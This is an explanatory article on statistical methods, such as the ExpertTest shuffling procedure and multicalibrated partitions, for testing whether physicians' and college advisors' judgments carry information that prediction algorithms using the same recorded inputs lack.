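# Using human judgment on inputs that prediction algorithms cannot tell apart

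## Why a less accurate expert can still improve a prediction

A prediction algorithm bases its forecast on a case's recorded features, so two cases with the same recorded features always get the same forecast. For example, when a patient arrives at the emergency department with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, a physician has to decide whether to admit the patient. A standard aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which rates risk from 0 to 23 using nine characteristics, including pulse, blood pressure, hemoglobin and liver disease. Two patients who match on all nine get the same score, and any other formula that uses only those characteristics would also give them the same forecast. But a physician who examines both might send one home and admit the other, and the admitted patient might turn out to need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding.

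*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) reports such pairs among 3,617 bleeding patients at three hospitals in one large academic health system. An outcome counted as adverse if the patient needed urgent intervention to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and then had to return to the hospital within 30 days. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, there were 42 in which physicians had admitted the patient with the adverse outcome and discharged the other, and 2 in which they had done the reverse. In the remaining pairs, both patients had the same decision or the same outcome, so those pairs are not evidence either way. The data do not show what the physicians noticed. One possibility is the use of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score leaves them out, but a physician can ask about them.

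Measured by accuracy, though, these physicians were not good predictors. If a decision to admit counts as a forecast of an adverse outcome, they were right about 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone who scored above 1 on a nine-item checklist, in line with US and international guidelines, was right about 60% of the time. The rule caught 98% of the patients in danger, close to the physicians' 99%, and was somewhat better at sending home those who did not need care. Physicians have good reason to lean toward admitting people, because a cut-off of 7 would have raised accuracy to 79% but sent home about a quarter of the patients who needed care.

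### Meehl and the broken leg

Earlier research on expert judgment gave reason to expect this. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgment with formulas based on past frequencies and found the formulas seldom worse and often better. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the evidence back to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board. Burgess scored 21 factors, such as age and whether a man had held a job, as 0 or 1 and added them up. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points in their favor committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess then compared his sum with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. The sum matched or beat both psychiatrists at predicting who would violate parole and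 who would not. It also gave a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists could mark a case as uncertain.

Later reviews found the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average in studies of health and behavior. Recht reports that, across their 136 comparisons, the formula won by roughly five percentage points or more in 46%, the two were within about five points in 48%, and the clinician clearly won in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 52% favored the formula, 38% were close and 10% favored the clinician.

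Many people find these figures hard to reconcile with experience, because a doctor in the room takes in more than the form records. According to Recht, the result nearly follows from the rules of the contest. Meehl gave the clinician and the formula the same data, limited the questions to those with a short list of possible answers, and judged both sides by their average performance over many cases. If we sort the cases into groups with identical inputs and score each forecast by its squared error (the square of the difference between forecast and outcome), the single forecast with the lowest average error for each group is the group's average outcome. If the future resembles the past, a table of past frequencies supplies roughly that number, and a clinician with the same data can at best equal it. A clinician who gives different forecasts to members of the same group, without any further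 information, only adds scatter around that number and so increases the average error.

That argument assumes there is "nothing further to go on," but Meehl knew that clinicians sometimes do have something further. In the fourth chapter of his book, he gives the example of Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the estimate to nearly zero, while a table with no column for broken legs will still give 90%. One could add that column, but it would not help when something else keeps Glotz home next month.

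Meehl still thought that clinicians who claim to notice broken legs should be judged by their record. Once a clinician has made his guesses, Meehl wrote, "we can check up on him actuarially." This is a fair reply to an overconfident clinician, since somebody who sees broken legs everywhere will do worse than the table. But average accuracy over all Fridays mixes the skill of using the facts that the table also contains with the skill of knowing about the leg. A person who is poor at the first will have a poor average even if they are excellent at the second.

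### Two coins

X stands for the inputs, the recorded features that the algorithm can use. Y is the outcome, usually a number between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that a patient has an adverse outcome. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the expert prediction, either the person's own forecast or a decision that can stand in for one. Side information is whatever the person uses that is not in X, such as the leg or the blood thinners. Mean squared error is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over cases. When forecasts and outcomes are all either 0 or 1, it equals the share of wrong forecasts, which was about 0.45 for the emergency physicians.

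Now take two fair coins, X and U, tossed independently, each worth +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let the outcome be

Y = 3X + U.

(Y now runs from −4 to 4, only to keep the arithmetic in whole numbers.) The algorithm has only X. Since U is equally likely to add or subtract 1, the best available forecast is 3X, which is always off by 1 and so has a mean squared error of 1. The expert has both coins but gives the first far too little weight, and predicts Ŷ = X + U. That forecast is always off by 2, so its mean squared error is 4.

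| X | U | Outcome Y | Algorithm, 3X | Expert, Ŷ = X + U | 2X + Ŷ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −4 |

The expert's forecast is further from the truth than the algorithm's in all four rows, so even someone who could choose between them case by case would never have reason to choose the expert's. Yet adding 2X to the expert's forecast, Ŷ, gives exactly Y in every row. This works because the expert's forecast contains U, which the algorithm lacks, and the expert's mistake involves only X, which the algorithm has and can use to correct the mistake.

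How the two forecasts are combined matters. A plain average has a mean squared error of 1.25, which is worse than the algorithm alone. The best weighted average gives the expert a fifth of the weight and lowers the error to 0.8, still well above zero. Correcting the expert's forecasts without using X does not work either, since the best such correction is to double every forecast, which leaves an error of 2. Alur and colleagues use a similar but noisier example in their 2023 paper, with an expert who responds only to whether X and U are positive or negative. They show that the algorithm can beat this expert even after the best straight-line correction of the expert's forecasts, although those forecasts contain information about U that no algorithm using only X could supply.

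If a third coin, V, that has no connection with the outcome replaces U in the expert's forecast, the expert predicts X + V. Nobody could tell this expert from the earlier one using the inputs and forecasts alone. Whenever X is +1, each of them predicts 2 half the time and 0 half the time. But the new expert's forecasts add no useful information, so the best prediction from X and Ŷ together is 3X, which ignores Ŷ. Real judgments can also vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Alur and colleagues cite research by Eren and Mocan, who found that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly.

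Accuracy separates the two experts only by luck. The one with V has a mean squared error of 6 and the one with U has 4, but a forecaster who knows nothing about U and always predicts 2X has an error of 2. Those forecasts are worthless to anyone who already has X, whereas the expert's knowledge of U would have made the prediction perfect. A ranking by accuracy can therefore put a useless forecaster above a useful one. A hospital deciding whether to drop its physicians' judgment learns very little from comparing 55% with 60%.

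### What to measure instead

Covariance with the outcome distinguishes these forecasters when X is held fixed. The covariance of two quantities is the average, over cases, of the product of their deviations from their own averages. It is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together, and zero when they have no straight-line relation. Over all cases, the forecasts of the expert who knows U have a covariance of 4 with the outcome, and those of the expert who follows V have a covariance of 3, because both experts follow X to some extent. Among cases with X = +1, the first expert's covariance is 1 and the second's is 0. The forecaster who always predicts 2X also gets 0, because that forecast doesn't vary when X is fixed. Comparing cases with the same X corresponds to comparing the two bleeding patients with identical records.

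Calibration, which people often want from a forecaster, does not help with this problem. A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes match the forecasts on average, so that 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the adverse outcome. In the coin example, the algorithm is calibrated even though it lacks U, because Y averages 3 when it predicts 3. The expert knows U but is not calibrated, because Y is 4 every time the expert says 2. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, point out that calibration is a weak condition, since a constant forecast equal to the average outcome satisfies it. About 42% of the bleeding patients had an adverse outcome, so a forecast of 42% for every patient would be calibrated but useless for deciding whom to admit.

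Hospitals and firms would like complementarity, which means that the human and the algorithm together predict better than either does alone. The coin example is an extreme case, with errors of 1 and 4 separately and 0 together. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch reported a milder and more realistic case from business forecasting in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990). Combining a simple statistical model with a manager's intuition beat both the model and the manager in all five forecasting situations they examined. On average, the combination's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, was 0.09 higher than that of the better of the two, a gain of about 16%. Five situations is a small sample, but the finding does not contradict the long run of results since Meehl. Those studies compared the accuracy of clinicians and formulas, and the less accurate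 of the two may still have had something to contribute.

In their 2024 paper, Alur and colleagues therefore ask instead whether human judgment can improve on the best algorithm that an organization could feasibly use. That leaves three questions, and a favorable answer to one does not guarantee favorable answers to the others.

The expert with U knows something extra, unlike the expert with V. A statistical test on cases with identical or nearly identical inputs can often show which kind of expert one has.

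That knowledge is hard to use in practice. The formula 2X + Ŷ was easy to find because the example defined the outcome. Normally, somebody has to learn the formula from joint data, meaning past cases that record the inputs, the expert's prediction and the true outcome, and there may be few such cases with the same inputs. When Alur and colleagues sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the nine inputs to the score, they got 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Physicians' decisions may be informative on average across those groups even though nobody can tell in which groups they would improve the prediction.

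The formula requires a forecast that the expert made without copying the algorithm. An expert who sees the algorithm's 3X first may repeat it, and then Ŷ no longer contains U. Another may override it with X + U and do worse than the algorithm alone. Recht counts fatigue and the slow erosion of expertise among the natural shortcomings of algorithmic decision aids, and either could weaken the expert's judgment. Measuring how often people defer or override too much requires experiments on people who can see an algorithm's output as they work.

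## Testing whether an expert knows something the data do not contain

The coin example listed U, so anyone could see which expert's forecasts contained it. A hospital has only the inputs X, the physician's decision Ŷ and the outcome Y. In their 2023 paper, Alur and colleagues showed that these can be enough to tell the two kinds of expert apart. They start from a null hypothesis, the claim that a statistical test tries to reject:

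H₀: given X, the expert's prediction Ŷ and the outcome Y are independent.

H₀ means that, among patients with the same inputs, those whom physicians admit are as likely to have an adverse outcome as those whom they send home. It can hold for an accurate physician, because following X closely may be enough to be accurate. It can also hold for physicians who treat patients with the same inputs differently, as long as the differences in treatment are unrelated to the outcome. In the coin example, H₀ holds for the expert who follows V but not for the one who knows U. If H₀ is false, Ŷ contains information about Y that no function of X can supply, so there is no need to choose an algorithm for comparison.

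### Swapping predictions

Suppose a physician admits one of two patients with identical inputs and sends the other home. If H₀ is true, exchanging the two decisions gives a record that was just as likely as the real one, whatever the outcomes turned out to be. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general form of this argument, in which two variables (here, decisions and outcomes) are independent under H₀ within a group of cases that share the same inputs, so shuffling one of them is valid. But if physicians tend to admit the patient in danger, exchanging their decisions will usually make the decisions fit the outcomes worse.

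Alur and colleagues turn this into a procedure that they call ExpertTest:

1. Find the two cases whose inputs are closest, set them aside as a pair, and repeat with the remaining cases until there are L pairs.
2. Compute the expert's loss on these pairs, such as the mean squared error or the share of wrong decisions.
3. For each pair, toss a fair coin and exchange the expert's two predictions if it lands heads. Leave the inputs and outcomes where they are, and compute the loss again.
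4. Repeat step 3 many times, starting from the real data each time. The number of repetitions is K.
5. Count the share of shuffled data sets with a lower loss than the real data, breaking ties at random. This share, τ, is effectively the p-value, the probability of doing as well as the expert did by luck alone. If it is small, reject H₀.

The test can detect an expert's knowledge even when the expert's predictions are inaccurate, because it compares the expert's loss with the loss after those same predictions are shuffled, not with an algorithm's loss. If a pair has outcomes y₁ and y₂ and predictions ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, swapping the predictions changes the total squared error by 2(y₁ − y₂)(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂). This is positive whenever the case with the higher prediction also has the higher outcome. In the coin example, two cases with X = +1 can have outcomes of 4 and 2, for which the expert who knows U predicts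 2 and 0. The total squared error is 8 before the swap and 16 after it. The expert gives X too little weight, but this lowers both predictions equally, so it cancels in ŷ₁ − ŷ₂. For the expert who follows V, a swap is as likely to lower the error as to raise it.

The researchers simulated a noisier example of their own, in which the expert's mean squared error was 2.67 and the algorithm's was 1.33. ExpertTest still rejected H₀ 94% of the time at the 5% level, using 100 pairs from 1,000 cases. When the researchers added U to the inputs, so that the expert no longer had private information, the test rejected H₀ only 3% of the time.

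### The bleeding patients

The emergency department data cover 2014 to 2018. X consists of the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score: blood urea nitrogen (a waste product that the kidneys clear), hemoglobin, systolic blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools, fainting and sex. Many patients match exactly because the score groups each of the four measurements into coarse levels, with only two for pulse. As before, a decision to admit counts as a forecast of an adverse outcome.

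| Rule | Share admitted | Accuracy | Patients with an adverse outcome admitted | Other patients sent home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

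Judged by these totals, the physicians closely resemble a rule that admits everyone with a score above 0. But that rule makes the same decision for any two patients with identical inputs, so exchanging its decisions within such pairs would change nothing. Alur and colleagues ran ExpertTest on the physicians with 1,000 shuffles and several numbers of pairs:

| Pairs | Swaps that raise the loss | Swaps that lower the loss | τ | Pairs with differing inputs |
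| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 | none |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 | none |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 | none |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 | none |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 | 265 |

A swap changes the number of errors only if the two patients had different decisions and different outcomes. In the first row, 6 of the 100 pairs meet this condition. A swap adds two errors in five of these pairs and removes two in the sixth. Each pair has an even chance of being swapped, so there are 64 equally likely results for the six pairs. The shuffled data have fewer errors than the real data in only one result, where only the sixth pair is swapped. They tie in six results, one where no pair is swapped and five where the sixth pair is swapped along with exactly one other. Ties count half, so the p-value is 1/64 plus half of 6/64, or 0.0625. The reported 0.061 differs slightly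 because it comes from 1,000 random shuffles.

The same arithmetic gives about 0.0009 for 250 pairs, which is below the reported 0.003 by about two shuffles in a thousand. For 1,000 pairs, it gives about 3 in 100 billion, far below the smallest value that 1,000 shuffles can produce. The evidence against H₀ is therefore very strong, though it comes from only 44 pairs. A p-value does not measure how much the physicians' knowledge would improve a forecast.

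The result also does not depend on how much worse it is to send home a patient in danger than to admit someone unnecessarily. Each harmful swap creates one error of each kind, and each helpful swap removes one of each, so any positive weights on the two errors give the same p-value.

### Pairs that do not quite match

When paired patients have identical inputs, the chance of rejecting a true H₀ at level α is at most α + 1/(K + 1), whatever the distribution of the data. This bound can fail when the patients are only similar. Suppose physicians know nothing beyond the inputs, and admit 90% of patients with one hemoglobin reading and 80% of those with a slightly higher one. For a pair with these two readings, the chance that they admit only the patient with the lower reading is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance that they admit only the other is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. When they admit exactly one of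 the two, it is therefore the patient with the lower reading 69% of the time, but a test that swaps decisions with a fair coin assumes 50%. If low hemoglobin also makes an adverse outcome more likely, these swaps will tend to raise the loss, and physicians with no private information will appear to have some.

Alur and colleagues bound the damage. Let ε be the largest gap, over all the pairs, between 50% and the correct probability for the coin (0.19 in the hemoglobin example). Then, if H₀ is true,

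P(τ ≤ α) ≤ α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1).

The term in square brackets is an upper limit on the error that imperfect matches can add, and it grows quickly with the number of pairs. With ε = 0.001, it is about 0.10 for 100 pairs and 0.63 for 1,000. In one simulation with 500 cases and three continuous inputs, a test that used every possible pair rejected H₀ every time, even though the expert had no private information.

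Using fewer pairs is safer but makes real knowledge harder to detect. In simulations where every pair had one positive and one negative outcome, and the expert matched predictions to outcomes correctly 70% of the time, 20 pairs gave about a 50% chance of rejecting H₀, and 40 gave about 80%. Hospital data are much less efficient, because only 44 of 1,000 pairs of bleeding patients carried any information.

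Adding inputs makes close matches rarer. Alur and colleagues prove that the rate of false rejections approaches the chosen level in large samples if the expert's predictions vary smoothly with X and the number of pairs, L, grows more slowly than n^(1/d), where n is the number of cases and d the number of inputs. For 3,617 patients and nine continuous inputs, n^(1/d) is about 2.5. This suggests that the guarantee offers little when X is a long medical record and exact matches are rare, although a growth rate is not a rule for choosing L in a single study.

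Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, recount a theorem by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters: if a test stays within its stated false rejection rate for every continuous distribution that satisfies H₀, it does no better than chance at detecting any continuous distribution that violates H₀. Tests that shuffle within groups of similar cases avoid this limit by assuming that similar inputs go with similar behavior. Chen and colleagues also found that groups of two, as in ExpertTest, lose at most a constant factor in power when the relationships vary smoothly, so small groups are a reasonable choice.

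An analyst can also avoid matching by fitting one model that predicts Y from X and another that predicts Ŷ from X, then checking whether their errors are correlated. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) uses shuffling to set the threshold for such tests and proves that, to a first approximation, this does not reduce their power. However, its exact guarantee for small samples also requires Y or Ŷ to be unrelated to X, and an expert's predictions rarely are.

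One can also simplify X. When Alur and colleagues matched patients on the total score alone, 1,000 pairs gave 36 harmful swaps and 3 helpful ones. Matching on the score is easy, but it supports only the conclusion that physicians know something beyond the score, which a different formula with the same nine inputs might still capture. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) works between these extremes, using groups in which inputs can differ but which no available model can separate further.

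### What a rejection does and does not establish

A rejection of H₀ applies only to the inputs in X. The bleeding study shows that no formula using those nine coarse inputs could entirely replace the physicians' judgment, but a model with the patient's full record might. For instance, the medication list might include the blood thinners, and the physician's notes might mention whatever else caused concern.

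The physicians might even have been using the score's own inputs, since they could see the exact hemoglobin value and the score uses only a range. Alur and colleagues checked this by matching patients on the original measurements. No two patients were then identical, but 1,000 pairs were nearly so, and these produced 36 harmful swaps and 6 helpful ones. Exact laboratory values therefore probably do not explain the finding. With 1,808 pairs, some paired patients were more than 30% of the maximum possible distance apart, and the researchers warn that false rejections are much more likely at such distances.

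Side information could also be about the hospital rather than the individual patient. The data come from three hospitals, and the hospital is not one of the nine inputs. If one hospital served sicker patients and its physicians admitted more people, admission would be correlated with adverse outcomes in pairs drawn from different hospitals, even if no physician could distinguish two patients at the same hospital. Adding the hospital to X would rule out this explanation.

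Failing to reject H₀ is even weaker evidence. The bleeding study's 1,000 pairs left almost no doubt that H₀ was false, but with only 100 pairs the result would not have been significant at the usual 5% level.

#### Outcomes that depend on the decision

ExpertTest requires the outcome of every case, but an earlier decision often determines which outcomes anyone can see. This is called the selective labels problem. A college, for example, learns how its admitted students perform but not how the applicants it rejected would have done. The bleeding study partly avoids this problem because the researchers could see whether patients who went home came back. But they could see only returns to the same health system, and they counted only returns with signs of bleeding. A patient who went to a hospital outside that system appears in the data as a successful discharge. Such omissions make physicians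 look better than they were, both in the test and in the 99% figure in the accuracy table.

The decision to admit a patient may also change the outcome. The test assumes it does not, which Alur and colleagues call an important limitation. If physicians admitted patients by tossing a coin, and specialists sometimes treated bleeding that would have stopped on its own at home, admitted patients would have more recorded adverse outcomes and ExpertTest could wrongly detect expertise. Admission can also hide real expertise if it prevents deaths, because patients whom physicians rightly judged to be in danger may then have good outcomes.

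The researchers give two reasons to think these effects are limited here. At these hospitals, a gastrointestinal specialist usually decides on urgent treatment, not the emergency physician who admitted the patient. In their 2024 paper, Alur and colleagues also argue that the decision to admit does not change how severe the patient's condition already is. That is true, but the recorded outcome is treatment, death or return, and all three can depend on whether the patient is admitted. A ratio of 42 to 2 is hard to attribute entirely to such effects, though the data do not show how much of it they explain.

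### From forecasts to actions: college advising

The purpose of many jobs is to change outcomes. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted ExpertTest to academic advisors at Georgia State University, who try to help students stay enrolled and earn good grades. The university took part in a randomized trial of a program that combined an early-warning algorithm with regular reviews of degree plans and prompt help from advisors. At Georgia State, 520 students received the program and 517 received ordinary advising. After six years, the program had raised the graduation rate by 7%. The trial shows that the program as a whole worked there, but not whether the advisors' judgment contributed.

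Five advisors logged 5,269 meetings with the 520 students, ticking which of 20 interventions they had used, such as advising a student to correct a schedule or see an instructor. Schechtman and colleagues removed students with missing data, leaving 424 students and 3,507 meetings. They replaced the prediction Ŷ with whether an advisor used a given intervention with a student that semester. The outcomes were a semester grade average of at least 3.5 and enrollment in the next semester. They matched students within the same semester on characteristics recorded at university entry, including high school grades and test scores but not race. They used 800 pairs for grades and 700 for enrollment.

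Good help may go mainly to students in trouble, so an effective intervention can go together with bad outcomes. Schechtman and colleagues therefore tested each intervention in both directions, which meant 40 tests per outcome. At the 5% level, 40 tests would produce two false alarms on average even if no intervention had any connection with the outcome. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and, roughly speaking, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. This aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings below 5%. Five interventions passed:

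| Intervention | Outcome it predicted | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developing a degree plan | Higher grades | 0.040 |
| Advice to schedule an appointment | Lower grades | 0.040 |
| Advice to correct a schedule | Lower grades | 0.050 |
| Warning about progress toward the degree | Lower grades | 0.050 |
| Advice about a recommended schedule | Enrollment the next semester | 0.040 |

These values are close to the limit partly because of the number of shuffles. The smallest p-value that 1,000 shuffles can give is 1/1001, and 40 times that is 0.03996, so a lone finding can barely pass. But the evidence is also much weaker than in the bleeding study. For degree plans and grades, 70 swaps raised the loss and 41 lowered it, compared with 42 and 2 for the physicians.

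The findings also depend on choices in the analysis. Including students whose transfer status was missing raised the p-values for schedule corrections and warnings about progress to 0.16 and 0.20. One advisor had logged interventions inconsistently, so the researchers repeated the tests without that advisor's students and reported that the results did not change. But their appendix lists a p-value of 0.16 for the link between recommended schedules and enrollment without those students. For grades, it lists the same 40 p-values as the original analysis, to six decimal places. Since the test involves random shuffling and the sample should have been smaller, the original figures may have been copied by mistake.

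The choice of X also matters here. The students' records include grades and credits from every semester, but the researchers matched students only on characteristics from before their first semester, because the test does not handle data that accumulate over time. An advisor who looked up last semester's grades could therefore pass the test without knowing anything beyond the university's records.

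#### Why the records cannot settle the matter

Schechtman and colleagues call an action expertly targeted if it improves the student's outcome, the advisor chose it because of information not in X, and it helps more because that information is true of the student. They prove that no amount of data on X, the actions and the outcomes can show that an action was expertly targeted without further assumptions. They do this by constructing two situations that produce the same data, only one of which involves expertise.

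Suppose nobody at either of two colleges succeeds without an advisor's help. At the first, half the students have a hidden problem. The advisor notices and helps all of them, along with a random half of the other students. Help always works for students with the problem and works half the time for the rest. At the second college, there are no hidden problems. The advisor helps a random three-quarters of the students, and help works five times out of six. At both colleges, out of every eight students on average, five get help and succeed, one gets help and fails, and two get no help and fail. Given enough students, ExpertTest would reject H₀ at both colleges because students with help do better than students without it.

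An experiment could distinguish the two colleges. If a lottery decided who got help, the success rate among those who got it would fall from five-sixths to three-quarters at the first college, where the advisor's choices had been raising it, and stay at five-sixths at the second. The Georgia State trial randomized entry to the program but not the individual interventions, so it does not provide this comparison. A rejection by itself shows only that the action changes the outcome for some students, that the advisor uses information outside X, or both.

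This is why the researchers also read the advisors' written comments. Some describe knowledge that would be hard to find in a database. One student had a health condition that made long walks difficult and needed classrooms close together. Another was in college mainly because their father wanted it, and the advisor looked for classes that might inspire the student. But many comments suggest that the link with enrollment could have arisen without any skill on the advisor's part. When advisors gave a reason for discussing a recommended schedule, it was always that the student had asked, and students who ask about next semester's classes probably already intend to come back. Even so, the comments include 81 cases in which advisors adapted the schedule itself to the student.

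When advisors recommended that a student schedule an appointment, the reason they usually gave was that the student had missed one, had not made one or seemed disengaged. These reasons might well predict poor grades, but a university could record missed appointments and add them to X. The comments hardly help explain why advisors used degree plans, because they gave a reason in only 6 of the 2,384 meetings where they logged that intervention.

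Schechtman and colleagues estimate that advisors may have used expertise to target two-thirds of their interventions, because the five kinds that passed the test account for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the cleaned data. The estimate counts every use of a kind that passed on average, including routine uses and those that students requested. It is better read as the share of interventions that merit further investigation than as the share that required an advisor's judgment.

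## Groups of inputs that no available model can separate

The nine coarse inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score allow more than 5,000 combinations, so most of the 669 groups of patients with identical inputs were small. A hospital would have to run 669 tests to find out in which groups its physicians add something. To allow for that many tests, Alur and colleagues lowered the significance level for each group from 5% to 0.05/669, or about 0.00007. A group of ten patients is too small to reach that level. Even if physicians admitted five of the ten and were right about all ten, a shuffling test would give a p-value of 1/252, or about 0.004. The problem is worse with chest X-rays, because practically no two images match pixel for pixel.

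Patients in a group can have different inputs even though no model a hospital could run can identify which of them are in more danger. For prediction, those patients might as well be identical, and a physician who can identify the ones in more danger adds information that the models lack. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur and colleagues turn this idea into a definition.

### The definition

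The model class F is the set of prediction models that someone could use for the task. Each model gives every case a forecast between 0 and 1. A group of cases S is α-indistinguishable for F if every model f in F satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α.

In other words, among the cases in S, no model's forecasts rise or fall with the outcome by more than a small amount. Here α is a tolerance, not a significance level as it was in ExpertTest.

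Since forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, their covariance can never exceed 0.25 in absolute value, so every group meets the condition when α = 0.25. For a model that gives only yes or no answers, the covariance is the share of the group that the model flags, multiplied by the difference between the average outcome of the flagged cases and that of the whole group. With α = 0.01, if a model flags half of the patients, their rate of adverse outcomes must be within two percentage points of the group's rate. The condition allows much larger differences when a model flags few patients. If half of the group has an adverse outcome, a model could flag 2% of the patients, be right about all of them, and have a covariance of 0.01.

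A multicalibrated partition puts each case in exactly one group, and each group is α-indistinguishable for F. The term comes from *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021), which requires the limit to hold only on average over the groups, whereas Alur and colleagues require it in every group. Knowing a patient's group may be very informative, but once we know it, no model in F adds much.

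How fine the groups have to be depends on F. If F contains a single model, the model's level sets are enough, because its forecast is constant within each level set and therefore has zero covariance with any other variable there. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score gives at most 24 groups, one for each possible score.

At the other extreme, F contains every function of X. One of those functions is the true average outcome for each X, so two different inputs can share a group with α = 0 only if their average outcomes are equal. Nobody knows those averages in advance, so the only groups sure to have α = 0 are those with identical inputs.

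Most useful classes lie in between. A regression tree sorts cases by a series of yes/no questions about their inputs and assigns a forecast to each final branch. Its depth is the maximum number of questions used to sort any one case. When F was the class of trees of depth three, the bleeding patients fell into only seven groups.

### Two inputs, four cases

Let X₁ and X₂ each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and let Y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

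| X₁ | X₂ | Outcome Y | Best linear forecast | Tree of depth two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Half of the cases with X₁ = 1 have Y = 1, and so do half of the cases with X₁ = 0, so X₁ has no covariance with Y. The same is true of X₂, and therefore of any linear function a + bX₁ + cX₂. For linear functions, the four cases form one indistinguishable group with α = 0, and the best linear forecast is 0.5 for all four.

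A tree of depth two can split on X₁ and then on X₂, which is enough to reproduce Y exactly. Its covariance with Y is 0.25, the largest possible, so for these trees the four cases do not form an indistinguishable group. They form two groups, one with both cases where Y is 1 and one with both cases where Y is 0. Neither group needs to be split further, because Y does not vary within it.

A small change to F can matter as much as switching from linear functions to trees. Suppose F also includes rules that apply a cut-off to a linear function, such as "predict 1 if X₁ + X₂ is at least 1." This rule is right in three of the four cases and has a covariance of 0.125 with Y, so the single group no longer passes.

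A person who has noticed the pattern can predict Y correctly every time. Within the single group, this person's predictions have a covariance of 0.25 with the outcome, while every linear function has zero covariance with it. The person uses only X₁ and X₂, unlike the expert in the coin example, who knew U. An expert who is informative within an indistinguishable group may therefore have side information, a rule that F lacks, or both.

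### Finding the groups

When F is a short list of existing models, the simplest method is to group cases by the forecasts they receive. Alur and colleagues did this with eight models that classify chest X-rays. Grouping the images requires only the models' eight yes/no answers for each one, not the pixels or the training data. Images with the same eight answers form a group with α = 0, and there are at most 2⁸ = 256 such groups.

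To get fewer and larger groups, the researchers used a standard clustering algorithm that tries to keep each model's answers close together within each cluster. They prove that a group is α-indistinguishable if no model's forecasts within it span more than 4α. Such forecasts have a standard deviation of at most 2α, and the outcome's standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the covariance between them cannot exceed the product, α. When models answer only yes or no, as the X-ray models do, their answers within a group span either 0 or 1. A span of 1 gives α = 0.25, which every group satisfies, so the result is useful only for clusters in which each model gives all the images the same answer.

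The same reasoning covers some infinite classes of models. If no model's forecast can change quickly as the inputs change, cases with similar inputs must get similar forecasts, so one can group cases by distance. But matches then become scarce again. Suppose nine inputs each run from 0 to 1, and a forecast can change by no more than the largest change in any one input. Reaching α = 0.05 this way means cutting each input's range into five slices, which makes 5⁹, or nearly two million, groups.

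#### Boosting

For richer classes, Alur and colleagues use an algorithm called LSBoost, from Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*. Boosting means building a strong model out of many weak ones. LSBoost works as follows:

1. Start with any model and round its forecasts to multiples of 1/m.
2. Sort the cases by their current forecast, so that each level set can be treated separately.
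3. In each level set, find the model in F with the lowest squared error on the cases there.
4. Replace the current forecasts in that level set with those of the new model, and round again.
5. If the mean squared error over all cases fell by at least α/2B, return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and keep the forecasts from before this last round.

B is the upper limit on the squared size of the functions the guarantee covers, and it equals 1 for forecasts between 0 and 1. The algorithm sets m to 2B/α. The error starts at 1 or less, cannot fall below 0, and drops by at least α/(2B) in every round but the last, so LSBoost stops after at most about 2B/α rounds.

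The stopping rule works because any remaining association with the outcome offers a way to lower the error. Take a level set where the current forecast is v, and let c be the average there of h(X)(Y − v) for some function h in F. If c is positive, then h tends to be larger where v is too low. Changing the forecast from v to v + ηh(X), where η is a small number, lowers the mean squared error by

2ηc − η² × (average of h(X)²).

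The best choice of η reduces the squared error by c² divided by the average of h(X)². So when no model in F can noticeably improve on the forecast in any level set, c must be close to zero for every h. Globus-Harris and colleagues also prove the converse for a calibrated model, that if some model in F does better within a level set, an association remains there. Alur and colleagues adapt this to show that if no model in F lowers the squared error in any level set by as much as α², then the level sets form a partition in which no covariance exceeds 2α.

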